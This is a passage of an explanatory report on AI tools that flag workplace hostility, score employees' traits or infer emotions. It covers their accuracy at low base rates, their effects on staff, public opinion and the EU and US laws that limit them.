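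Only one of these newer studies used real conversations between colleagues in which discouraging remarks were as rare as they naturally are. *Assessing the feasibility of Large Language Models for detecting micro-behaviors* (Raut, Paromita and colleagues, 2025) used transcripts of five crews that each spent 45 days in a simulated NASA mission to a moon of Mars. Coders following a published framework had marked each of about 13,000 conversational turns as uplifting, discouraging or neither. Only 3.3% were discouraging. The best model, a small version of Llama 3.1, found 28% of the discouraging turns, and 15% of the turns it flagged as discouraging were correct. A RoBERTa model, an older type of language model, found 1% of the discouraging turns.

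The table shows what would happen to each detector if only 1% of the material were hostile and its error rates stayed the same.

| Study | Who supplied the labels | Hostile share of test data | Recall | Precision in the test | Precision at a base rate of 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and Yu (graph model, personal attacks) | About ten crowdworkers per comment | About 45% | 89% | 86% | 7% |
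| Arshadi Soufiani and colleagues | At least three crowdworkers per tweet | Over 80% | 98% | 98% | About 10% |
| Imran and colleagues | GPT-4o, checked by two researchers | 15% | 65% | 76% | 15% |
| Raut and colleagues | Coders using a published framework | 3.3% | 28% | 15% | 5% |

The last column shows that precision figures between 15% and 98% can all fall to 15% or less when hostility is rare. It does not rank the detectors, because they had different tasks. Today's language models are much stronger than the ones in these studies and probably make fewer mistakes, especially with sarcasm. An employer could check this by having people read a random sample of its own messages, including unflagged ones, and comparing their judgements with the software's.

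### What the words leave out

A better model can't recover information that the messages don't contain, such as whether a joke was friendly. In Imran's data, fewer than half of the ironic comments were toxic, and the researchers note that mockery and irony can be friendly banter. Crowdworkers who judge strangers' comments often can't tell banter from contempt, so a model trained on their labels doesn't learn the distinction. Their judgements can also be biased. Arshadi Soufiani and colleagues cite research in which some people were more likely to rate African American English as offensive.

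People who respond to abuse can look like abusers. Some of the toxic comments that Qiu's text detector missed were replies to someone else's insults, such as one telling a person that they had spent a long time insulting people. Counting such a reply as toxic makes sense if the aim is to find threads where something has gone wrong, but if an employer then counts flags by sender, the person who objected gets a flag too.

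Complaints can also be mistaken for hostility. Qiu and colleagues found that the phrase "code of conduct" was sometimes more common in hostile threads, usually because someone was pointing out that another person had broken the rules. Software that learned this association would flag the person who complained. Software that looks for insults could also flag an employee who quotes one when reporting it to HR.

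Some conflict is never logged. Developers at Google who reported pushback often described taking the discussion offline, so the logs may end just when a dispute becomes serious, or just before the two people settle it. Ignoring someone also leaves little text to analyse. When Egelman and colleagues invited developers to volunteer examples of bad reviews, the most common complaint was excessive delay, reported in 68 of 210 reviews.

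Finally, some conflict is useful. In nine of the 26 false alarms in Imran's study, the model correctly detected tension, often in technical disagreements, but overestimated its effect. In another five, it misread the tone, for instance by taking constructive criticism as dismissive. Such software may rate a team arguing about whether a design is safe worse than one whose members are afraid to object.

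### From flagged messages to risky people

Judging individuals by their total number of flags creates a new problem, because some people write more than others. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a detector flags 10% of harmless threads and 90% of hostile ones.

| Employee | Threads a year | Hostile threads | Expected flags | Share of threads flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil, writes a lot | 500 | 0 | 50 | 10% |
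| Civil, writes little | 50 | 0 | 5 | 10% |
| Hostile in one thread in ten, writes little | 50 | 5 | 9 | 18% |

Ranking employees by number of flags would put the civil employee who writes a lot far above the one person who is actually hostile. Jobs that involve the most writing, such as coordinating projects or answering complaints, would appear to carry the highest risk of conflict.

Dividing each person's flags by their number of threads corrects for volume, but chance then has more effect on the rates of people who write little. About 6% of civil employees with 50 threads a year would get nine or more flags by chance alone. If a firm had 1,000 employees who each wrote that much, and ten of them were hostile in one thread in ten, about 57 civil employees and six hostile ones would reach nine flags. Roughly one in ten of the people flagged that often would be hostile, so the base-rate problem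 also applies to judgments about individuals.

Analyzing more messages reduces random error but does not correct a consistent one. If the software mistakes an employee's blunt writing for conflict and flags 20% of their harmless threads, it will produce about 100 false flags in 500 such threads. Another year of data would make the score look more certain without making it more accurate. The same applies to someone who writes in a second language or a dialect that the software handles badly.

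There are reasonable arguments for looking at patterns across messages. Software can follow a manager's digital behaviour over years and across many subordinates, as To points out, whereas each subordinate sees only their own part. Qiu and colleagues cite research in which people with a history of hate speech were more likely to repeat it. A count of incidents that a human reader had confirmed, with the context of each, would be much better evidence than a count of flags that nobody has checked.

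Commercial interest in profiling individuals goes beyond bullying. *Employees as Risks* (Christl, 2024), a case study for the Vienna research group Cracked Labs, examines the behavioural profiling of staff for cybersecurity, insider threats and rule compliance. The detection studies described here all covered comments, conversations or reviews. None gave employees a conflict-risk score and then checked who went on to mistreat a colleague, so their accuracy figures can't support such a score.

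To test the software properly, researchers would score all employees, hide the scores from managers, and ask colleagues some months later how each person had treated them. Managers who saw the scores would watch high scorers more closely and record more incidents against them, which would make even a worthless score look accurate. The score would also have to predict better than either the number of messages a person sends or the complaints already on file.

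## What scoring and monitoring do to employees

Most of the harm from a wrong score or flag falls on the person it describes. An accurate one can also harm that person by exposing something they would rather keep private. But some employees are worse off without monitoring, because a colleague abuses them in messages that no one else reads.

### Five interests and where they collide

Privacy matters even when the software's inferences are correct. For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 US workers about software that infers emotions from faces, voices or text. One of them, a teacher, objected even to software that would show she was happy in her job, because she felt nobody needed to know that. A social worker accepted staff surveys, where she could choose what to answer, but did not want her employer to work out her feelings from how she wrote.

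Employees also have an interest in fair treatment. Koizumi and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT was biased against applicants whose résumés listed roles or awards that suggested a disability, although nobody had asked it to look for disabilities.

Staff need to be free to disagree and complain. Monitoring software may flag an employee as a conflict risk for telling a colleague that a remark broke the code of conduct. Employees who suspect this may stop putting complaints in writing, which leaves them without a record if they need one later.

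Employees can also have trouble getting rid of a label they did nothing to earn. Koizumi and colleagues give the example of a new employee who learns that coworkers already think of them as aggressive or rude because a language model inferred it from their application.

Protecting employees from abusive colleagues can be a reason to use detection software. Christopher To told Dunham that someone may get on well with a manager in person while the same manager treats a coworker very differently in private messages. That coworker might welcome software that reads those messages.

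One person can have several of these interests at once. An employee whose manager bullies them may want HR to see the manager's messages, but not their own messages telling a friend how much they hate the job.

### What Americans think of AI monitoring

Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 US adults in December 2022 for *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023). It asked whether they favoured, opposed or were not sure about particular uses of AI by employers. The table's figures come from Pew's *Americans' views on use of AI to monitor and evaluate workers*, except those for facial expressions, which come from TechRepublic's *66% of Americans Would Not Want AI to Help Make Hiring Decisions*.

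| Use of AI by employers | Share opposed |
| --- | --- |
| Analysing employees' facial expressions | 70% |
| Tracking workers' movements | 61% |
| Tracking when office workers are at their desks | 56% |
| Helping decide whom to fire | 55% |
| Recording what people do on work computers | 51% |
| Helping decide whom to promote | 47% |
| Evaluating how well people do their jobs | 39% |
| Analysing how retail workers deal with customers | 37% |
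| Monitoring driving on work trips | 34% |

People objected least to monitoring driving, which has a clear safety benefit, and most to reading faces, the use closest to inferring emotions or traits. None of the uses involved scoring personality or searching messages for bullying.

Pew also asked what would happen if employers used AI to collect and analyse information about how people do their jobs. Some 81% said workers would definitely or probably feel inappropriately watched, and 66% expected the information to be misused. But 46% expected less inappropriate behaviour at work, while 28% did not. Of those who saw racial bias in performance reviews as a problem, 46% thought AI would help and 13% thought it would make things worse.

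These are mostly opinions about something unfamiliar, since 62% of respondents had heard nothing about employers using AI in this way. The survey also took place only weeks after ChatGPT's release, and views may have changed since, as they can change quickly. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) cites Gartner surveys in which 10% of employees were willing to let their employer track personal data in 2015. In 2018, 30% were willing, and 50% were if the employer was open about the purpose.

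In a survey reported by the University of Michigan School of Information, people of colour in the US were generally more comfortable than white people with emotion-recognition software, except in job interviews and public spaces.

### Workers' accounts of emotion-reading software

Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 workers in 2021, for about 90 minutes each. Six knew that their employer used emotion-recognition software, and the other nine imagined that their existing monitoring, such as security cameras, could also read emotions. A customer service representative said the software prompted her to smile more during calls when it rated her as not perky enough.

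Workers already put on a cheerful face for customers, which sociologists call emotional labour. Several participants said this also protected them, because it let them decide how much their employer knew about their real feelings. Software that is supposed to detect those feelings removes that protection, and workers who fear being judged by it have to keep up the cheerful face all the time. Roemmich and colleagues identified possible harms to workers, including damage to their mental health, reputation, relationships and sense of autonomy.

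With 15 people, the study can show what kinds of harm workers fear, but not how common those fears are. In *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues analysed written answers from 395 US adults. They deliberately oversampled people of colour, transgender and non-binary people, and people who had experienced mental illness. About 32% saw no benefit to themselves, even though the survey had first described potentially beneficial uses. Others hoped for better wellbeing or less bias but still worried about losing their jobs. Some expected to fake the emotions their employer wanted, and some expected to quit.

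In a University of Michigan School of Information article, Nazanin Andalibi, who co-wrote both studies, quotes a participant with several health conditions who said that knowing about the analysis "would ironically have a negative effect on my mental health".

These reactions also affect accuracy. If staff act cheerful because software is monitoring them, it records a mood they may not feel. Raveendhran and Fast cite research in which workers under observation faked the activities that managers tracked, or hid their most innovative techniques. Staff who know that software analyzes the team chat can argue by phone instead, which makes the team look friendlier in the chat than it is.

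### Stress, performance and misconduct under monitoring

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples. Its measure of misconduct included wasting time online and mistreating people, as reported by employees or their coworkers.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
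| Job satisfaction | 16 | -0.10 | -0.16 to -0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | -0.01 | -0.06 to 0.03 |
| Misconduct | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

The harms are small on average. If half of a workforce were monitored, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker reported more stress than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56 times in 100. Monitoring did not improve performance, the benefit employers usually hope for.

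Laboratory studies found no correlation between monitoring and stress (0.00), but field studies found a correlation of 0.16. The difference is plausible, since a student observed sorting pegs for five minutes has little to fear from the result. However, few field studies assign monitoring at random. Employers may monitor stressful jobs more closely, in which case the jobs themselves would explain part of the 0.16 correlation.

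The finding on misconduct has the same problem. Monitoring may lead to misconduct by making people resentful, or employers may install it where misconduct is already common. The results also varied so much between studies that, if the true correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring would be associated with less misconduct in more than a quarter of settings. The average correlation therefore doesn't show that monitoring causes misconduct, but it also doesn't support the claim that monitoring generally prevents it.

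How an employer uses the data seems to matter a lot. Monitoring's correlation with job satisfaction was -0.25 where it came with performance targets and -0.08 where it did not. Where the system gave workers feedback, the correlation was -0.31 with satisfaction and 0.27 with stress. These feedback results may not apply to monitoring used as coaching, because feedback can be just a screen showing workers that they are behind. Siegel and colleagues found too few studies of monitoring intended for employee development to say how it affects satisfaction or stress.

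Half of the samples date from 2009 or earlier, and much of the field research took place in call centres. Analysing the tone of employees' messages is more intrusive than counting their calls, so these averages may understate its effects. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*, a 2026 review, found that AI used to monitor or control work was associated with more burnout, while AI that took over paperwork was associated with less.

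A second meta-analysis, by Daniel Ravid and colleagues in 2022, reached similar conclusions. According to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, it combined studies with more than 23,000 participants and found no correlation between monitoring and performance, and more stress under every type of monitoring. Workers who understood how their employer monitored them and would use the data thought the monitoring was fairer and were more satisfied with their jobs than those who got little explanation.

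Individual studies have more mixed results. The same article describes a 2020 study in which electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed their legal driving hours but more likely to crash. In a 2024 study on the freelancing site Upwork, the output of top performers fell by nearly 20% when they were allowed to switch off monitoring without being told why. It did not fall when they were told the option was a reward for good work. So monitoring had helped keep their output up, but recognition from a manager could replace it.

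### Whether people mind software more than a human supervisor

Experiments that compare software with human supervisors have produced opposite results. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments. In two of them, students on a video call thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. After three minutes, every group got a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone.

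| | Software | Human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment (157 students): criticised the monitoring | 31% | 7% |
| First experiment: ideas per student working alone | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| Second experiment (117 students): criticised the monitoring | 12% | 0% |
| Second experiment: ideas per student working alone | 6.2 | 7.7 |

In the first experiment, the human assistant spoke to the students, while the software sent text and stayed on the call throughout. The second experiment removed those differences, and the effects became smaller but did not disappear. Students supervised by software also felt less autonomous, which seemed to explain their complaints but not their lower output, so the reason for the drop in output is unclear. Everyone got the same scolding, whether or not they deserved it, and people may forgive an undeserved scolding more easily from a person than from software.

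Schlund and Zitek asked 814 adults to imagine working in telephone sales, where either a person or an algorithm would analyse some of their calls. Their intention to quit depended more on the purpose of the analysis than on who or what did it. When the aim was to evaluate them, intention to quit averaged 5.20 on a seven-point scale with the algorithm and 4.92 with the person, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. When the aim was to help them improve, it averaged 4.34 with the algorithm and 4.55 with the person.

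Raveendhran and Fast found the reverse in five experiments. People were more willing to accept tracking by technology alone than by humans, because they worried less about negative judgement and expected to feel more autonomous. The stated purpose of the tracking did not eliminate the effect, so purpose alone can't explain the conflicting results.

A more likely explanation is what people expect to happen to the data. Raveendhran and Fast tested tracking without human observers, as with a fitness watch that only its owner checks. At work, however, a conflict flag or trait score usually reaches a manager or HR, so employees face human judgement based on an inference that may lack context. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) argue in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* that this loss of context is central to how people respond. In their three-wave survey of European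 online crowdworkers, algorithmic surveillance was associated with lower trust, a weaker sense of fairness and more concern about privacy.

### How a wrong inference does its damage

A wrong score can change what a manager notices. Suppose two employees each snap at a colleague ten times a year. Their manager has read that one scored low on agreeableness, watches that person more closely, and notices five of that person's outbursts but only two of the other's. The file now seems to confirm the score, although the two snapped equally often.

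Managers may ignore the scores. Evaluators in the University of Georgia's interview research relied on AI scores, but the effect may be weaker for existing staff, because a manager who has worked with someone for years has more evidence about them than a person who has watched one video. The effect would probably be strongest when a new manager reads the files before getting to know the team.

Employers may then reuse the score in other decisions about the same person. Suppose three managers independently judge an employee for a promotion, a transfer and a pay rise, and each is wrong 30% of the time. All three will be wrong in about 3% of cases. If they instead rely on one stored score with the same error rate, all three will be wrong in 30% of cases. Koizumi and colleagues point out that software allows employers to keep inferences indefinitely and reuse them for other purposes, and that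 companies already trade predictions about people.

Employees often don't know that they are being scored or monitored. Someone who makes a bad impression in a conversation can notice a raised eyebrow and explain, but a score in a database gives no such signal. Koizumi and colleagues argue that automation therefore takes away the chance to correct a wrong assumption. Human prejudices can be just as invisible, and gossip also follows people from job to job. A stored score has one advantage over gossip, because an employer could show it to the employee and delete it, but the employer may not do so.

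Software can also read a team's mood correctly and still lead a manager to blame the wrong person. Keyia Burton, an analyst at Gartner, says in *Employee listening* (Green, 2026) that analysis of Slack messages and email can show that a team's tone has become more negative, but not whether the workload, a manager or a reorganisation caused it. If software turns the same messages into individual scores, the people who write most openly about a bad reorganisation will look like the problem.

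### The case for detecting abuse

Abuse at work does serious harm, and not monitoring messages also harms employees when it leaves abuse undetected. In the Harris Poll cited by Dunham, two-thirds of US workers said they had left a job because of a toxic boss. Respondents decided for themselves what "toxic" meant, so the figure covers more than bullying, but it suggests that many people deal with a bad manager by leaving.

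Complaints are a poor way to find such managers, because victims may fear retaliation. Suppose a manager demeans ten subordinates in private messages, and each independently has a 10% chance of complaining. The employer will receive no complaint 35% of the time and exactly one 39% of the time. It can easily dismiss a single complaint as a clash of personalities, so the pattern could stay hidden in about three cases out of four. Software that reads the manager's messages to all ten could reveal it without anyone having to complain.

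The studies of electronic monitoring provide little evidence about this benefit. They mostly measured how much people worked, and Siegel's outcomes did not include whether targets of abuse were better off. An employer could limit the harm to everyone else, for example by having a trained person read flagged messages before anyone records a name.

Detection also protects nobody unless the employer acts on it, and employers often fail to act on ordinary staff surveys. In research by the survey company Perceptyx, which Green cites, 71% of employees said their organisation shared the results, but only 51% said that improvements followed. If HR reads a victim's messages and nothing changes, the victim has lost some privacy without any benefit.

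Whether employees accept this kind of monitoring depends largely on whether they already trust their employer. Robert Hurley, who studies trust at Fordham University, told Dunham that employees who trust their organisation may believe monitoring is for their benefit, while those who don't will see it as Big Brother. He considers some monitoring necessary, because relying on goodwill leaves people exposed to misconduct that goes unpunished. He advises senior leaders to explain the monitoring in person and to involve employees in designing the system.

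Trust is probably low in workplaces where managers bully people, so the employees who most need protection are among the least likely to believe that monitoring software is there to protect them. Their doubt may be justified if those managers can see what the software flags. An employer could send the flags to an outside body or elected staff representatives instead.

### Whether a chance to object makes a judgement seem fairer

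Employees tend to find monitoring fairer when they have some control over it, according to research that Raveendhran and Fast review. A right to object after the fact is a weaker form of control, and experiments on it have had conflicting results.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people about an algorithm that decided on loans. Participants considered the procedure fairer when applicants could contest the decision. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight of the algorithm affected perceived fairness, which gives employers little reason to expect that a promise of human review will reassure staff.

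Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several kinds of appeal against social media moderation in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020). None made an automated decision seem fairer or more trustworthy than having no appeal at all. In their appeals, people disputed the decision, but also the goal of the moderation and the use of automation, neither of which an individual appeal could change.

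The title of the second study hints at one reason for the difference. An appeal may do little for people who expect the organisation to ignore it, and employees have a history with their employer that could lead them to expect this, while applicants for an imaginary loan have no history with the lender. Neither experiment took place at work, where objecting to a conflict flag could itself look like a sign of conflict.

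## Legal limits on inferring traits and emotions at work

Neither the European Union nor the United States forbids employers to score personality. Their laws restrict certain data, inferences and unequal results, so the same score can be lawful or unlawful depending on how the software produces it. The EU bans some tools regardless of their accuracy, and US law usually requires proof that a test works only after somebody has shown that it disproportionately excludes a protected group.

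### The EU ban on inferring emotions

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to vendors as well as employers, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets the ban. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include job applicants, contractors and trainees. It interprets the exceptions narrowly, so "safety" means protecting life and health, not property, and software for detecting burnout, depression or general stress among staff remains banned.

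The guidelines give many examples, and these bear most directly on scoring and conflict detection:

| Use of AI | Does the ban cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| Tracking call-centre workers' anger by webcam and voice | Yes |
| Tracking customers' anger by voice | No |
| Reading emotions during hiring or probation | Yes |
| Reading the emotional tone of a team's video calls, including to prevent conflict | Yes |
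| Inferring emotions from the way someone types | Yes |
| Inferring emotions from what someone writes | No |
| Counting how often a news presenter smiles | No |
| Detecting a driver's fatigue | No |
| Emotion recognition for a worker's own training | No, if HR never sees the results and they don't affect the job |

An employer therefore can't defend a tool that listens for rising tempers in meetings by saying that it wants to protect staff from conflict.

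### Written text and personality traits

The Commission reads the ban in Article 5(1)(f) as covering only emotion inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. The article itself does not mention biometric data. The Commission takes this limit from the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system", for consistency. On this reading, software that judges the mood of emails by their wording is outside the ban, though a court could read the article more widely.

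The Commission gives software that identifies the tone of an article as its example of permitted text analysis, but does not discuss transcripts of speech. If a transcript counts as text, a tool that infers emotions only from an interview's transcript would be lawful, while one that infers them from the recording would not.

This distinction has little to do with accuracy. The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. But emotional expression also varies in writing, where detectors misclassify banter as contempt. A stronger reason for the distinction may be that people choose their words more deliberately than their facial expressions, so inferring emotions from faces is more intrusive.

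The Commission's examples of emotions include anger, contempt and satisfaction, but no personality traits. The Commission warns vendors not to evade the ban by relabelling emotions as "attitudes", and finding that someone shows an angry attitude still counts as inferring an emotion. But a score for conscientiousness is not obviously an inference about an emotion. The ban probably applies when software infers a trait from emotions, for example by treating signs of contempt in a face as evidence of low agreeableness. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that scores traits directly from a recording, and no court appears to have ruled on one.

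Article 5(1)(c), the Act's ban on "social scoring", covers scores based on people's behaviour or their "known, inferred or predicted" personality characteristics over a period of time. It applies only if the score leads to worse treatment that is either in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. A score from a single interview would probably not meet the time condition. A conflict-risk score based on years of private social media posts comes closer to being banned, because the employer would be using data from private life to make decisions about work.

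The European Commission does not seem to regard ordinary vetting as social scoring. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a background-check system that analyses applicants' social media history and sorts them into low, medium and high risk. The draft treats this system as regulated rather than banned.

### High-risk duties and their postponement

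The EU AI Act classifies a system as "high-risk" if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring and managing workers. Vendors of such systems must manage risks, control data quality, document the system, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy.

The draft guidelines put most of the products in question on the list, including software that scores applicants' written or spoken answers, assigns tasks using personality tests, or monitors workers' behaviour. Such monitoring can cover how workers interact with colleagues, how likely they are to break workplace rules or how they engage with trade unions. A system stays on the list even if a person makes the final decision, because human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only minor tasks, but it never exempts those that profile people,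 and scoring someone's personality is a form of profiling.

Two exclusions in the draft matter for conflict detection. Systems that employers use only to meet outside legal obligations, such as record-keeping rules on market abuse, do not count as monitoring workers. The duties might therefore not apply to a bank that scans messages for market abuse, but the bank would lose the exclusion if it used the same software to judge how staff treat one another. The draft also excludes tools that support workers in their tasks and flag possible problems only to the worker. This might cover a program that privately warned someone that an unsent message sounded hostile, but not one that also alerted the manager.

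None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for employment systems as 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to launch early. The guidelines are not final either. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of 2026.

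When the duties apply, vendors will have to declare how accurate their systems are and which measure of accuracy they used. The Act does not require the measure to be based on later performance at work. A vendor whose software reproduces interviewers' ratings could presumably declare its agreement with those ratings instead.

### Stricter rules for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further for people who work through platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. It bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. The ban also covers moods that software infers from a courier's written messages, because it is not limited to biometric data. It applies from the start of recruitment.

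The directive's term "psychological state" fits a mood better than a trait, so a platform could argue that it excludes stable traits such as extraversion. No court appears to have settled the point. The argument has limited value, because the same article also bars platforms from processing private conversations, including those between workers and their representatives, and from inferring a worker's health or disability.

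Member states had to write these rules into national law by 2 December 2026. A directive does not normally bind private companies until a country has done so, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline may not yet be able to rely on it against the platform. The rules do not cover warehouse or office staff with an ordinary employer.

### Personality tests as medical examinations in the US

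The United States has no federal ban on inferring emotions at work. Illinois restricts the use of voiceprints and facial geometry, as Dunham notes, but most American limits come from older laws written for other purposes.

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars employers from giving applicants a medical examination before a job offer. After an offer, an employer may examine new staff if it examines everyone entering the same kind of job. It may examine current staff only if the examination is "job-related and consistent with business necessity". If a personality test counts as a medical examination, these rules limit when an employer can use it and sometimes prohibit its use.

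The leading decision is *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Rent-A-Center required employees who wanted a promotion to take nine tests, which included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that clinicians use in diagnosing mental disorders. One statement was "I commonly hear voices without knowing where they are coming from." The company scored the tests together and would not consider anyone with more than 12 "weighted deviations" for promotion. Three brothers who exceeded that number sued.

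Rent-A-Center argued that its test measured ordinary moods, such as how people feel when their team loses, and that someone might score high on depression because they had lost their keys that morning. The judges asked why a company would refuse to promote people for being sad on the day of the test. They reasoned that either the test was a very poor predictor of who would manage well or it measured more than a passing mood.

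The court relied on EEOC guidance, under which a test designed to identify a mental disorder is medical, while one that measures "honesty, preferences, and habits" is not. Rent-A-Center pointed out that no psychologist had interpreted the results and that the scoring method was meant for job selection. The court held that this did not matter because the MMPI was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness, and using it hurt the employment prospects of people with a mental illness.

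The court never examined whether the test predicted anything about managers, because Rent-A-Center chose not to argue that it was job-related.

Not all courts have taken this approach. According to the law review article *Personality Tests in Jeopardy*, earlier decisions generally found that a test was not medical if people without health training gave and interpreted it outside a medical setting. Under those decisions, trait-scoring software would almost never count as a medical test, since no clinician is involved. The Michigan Technology Law Review describes a split between the Seventh Circuit and the Eighth Circuit, which covers seven Midwestern and Southern states, and favors the Seventh's position.

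Under *Karraker*, an ordinary Big Five questionnaire is probably not a medical examination. Software used to find symptoms of mental illness, like the language models Ringwald's team applied to people's diaries, probably would be, because of that purpose. A machine score for emotional stability falls between the two. It measures a normal trait, but a strict cut-off could exclude nearly everyone with an anxiety or depressive disorder. Under California regulations in effect since October 2025, an automated test likely to reveal a disability can count as a medical inquiry.

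A test that is not medical can still violate the ADA, which separately bars tests that screen out disabled people unless the employer shows that the tests are job-related. The rule protects individuals as well as groups, so an autistic applicant who loses a job because of a personality score does not have to prove that autistic applicants generally fail the test. That would be hard to prove because few of them disclose their diagnosis. This part of the law is the most relevant to tests like Aon's.

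### Lie-detector laws and the CVS suit

The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants or staff. It covers voice stress analysers and similar devices used to judge a person's honesty. An American employer would probably break the Act by using a system like the Taiwanese one that looks for deception in applicants' faces. The Act does not cover written honesty tests, but Massachusetts includes written examinations in its definition of a lie detector.

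Brendan Baker sued CVS, the pharmacy chain, under the Massachusetts law over a video interview on HireVue's platform. He alleged that the interview was an illegal lie-detector test because software from another company, Affectiva, had analysed his facial expressions and CVS used the results to judge qualities such as integrity. In February 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. The parties settled later that year, so no court decided whether the software was a lie detector. HireVue had announced in January 2021 that it no longer analysed faces.

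The case still shows that vendors can create legal risk by how they describe their products. Claiming that a tool measures extraversion carries little risk under these laws, but claiming that it measures integrity does carry risk. Of the personality traits, honesty-humility has the machine score that most resembles a judgment of a person's honesty.

### When an employer must prove that a test works

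Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that it also covers neutral-looking requirements with unequal results, and Congress wrote that rule into the statute in 1991. A case has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular selection practice has an adverse impact on a protected group.
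2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less adverse impact.

Under Title VII, an employer has to show that a test is valid only after a challenger shows that groups pass it at different rates. The law would therefore allow an employer to use a worthless test, or even hire at random, as long as every group passed at the same rate. Racial gaps in personality scores are mostly small, so many trait scores may never be challenged on race, but gender gaps in machine scores are often large enough to prompt a challenge.

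The Uniform Guidelines, which federal agencies issued in 1978, describe the proof an employer needs to show that a test is valid. Courts have often relied on them, though they are not statute. An employer can show that people with higher scores perform better, and the relation should normally be statistically significant at the 5% level. The guidelines set no minimum correlation, but they call for close review of a test with a large adverse impact if the evidence for it is a low correlation in a very large sample. A test's reputation, or casual reports that it is valid, cannot replace evidence.

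Vendors of trait scores tend to offer another kind of evidence, which is that their scores agree with questionnaires or human raters. This agreement could support a claim of construct validity, meaning that the test measures a trait and that the trait matters for the job. But the guidelines generally require performance data to show that the trait matters for the job, so vendors would still need the study that most of them lack.

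The published evidence on machine trait scores would not meet this standard. Stevenor's study was far too small, and the Photo Big 5 study did not measure job performance. A vendor may hold better data than researchers have published. With 1,000 hires from similar jobs, even a correlation of 0.10 would be statistically significant, and the guidelines let an employer rely on someone else's study if the jobs are similar enough. HireVue's research on job-related competencies suggests that vendors can collect such data.

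Such an employer would still face the third step. If it also holds structured interviews, a machine score probably adds very little to their predictions, so an applicant could reasonably argue that the employer could drop the score with almost no loss. Cut-off scores can also be challenged. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a case about a running test for transit police, the Third Circuit required a discriminatory cut-off to reflect the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully. Few vendors could establish such a minimum for a trait like agreeableness in a job like accounting.

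### The federal retreat and *Mobley v. Workday*

The US government has largely stopped bringing cases based on adverse impact, which American law calls disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that on 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights law. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on assessing the adverse impact of hiring software. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue under Title VII and the ADA, but the EEOC no longer investigates these claims, and few applicants can afford the statistical experts.

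The most important private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued the HR software company in 2023, alleging that its tools had screened him out because of his race, age and disability. According to his complaint, some applications required a Workday-branded personality test. Workday was not the employer, but the court let the case proceed on the theory that it acted as the employers' "agent". According to the law firm Akin, this theory was plausible because Workday's customers had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. If the theory holds, vendors of trait scores could be liable for discrimination that results from those scores, and one lawsuit could cover many employers' decisions.

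In May 2025 the court let Mobley notify other applicants so that they could join the age claim. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) stresses that the ruling was preliminary, and that the court allowed the notices even though the applicants had sought different jobs at different companies. Workday then argued, as HR Dive reports, that the federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no right to sue over disparate impact, which two federal appeals courts had already held. The judge disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she had also declined to dismiss claims under California law.

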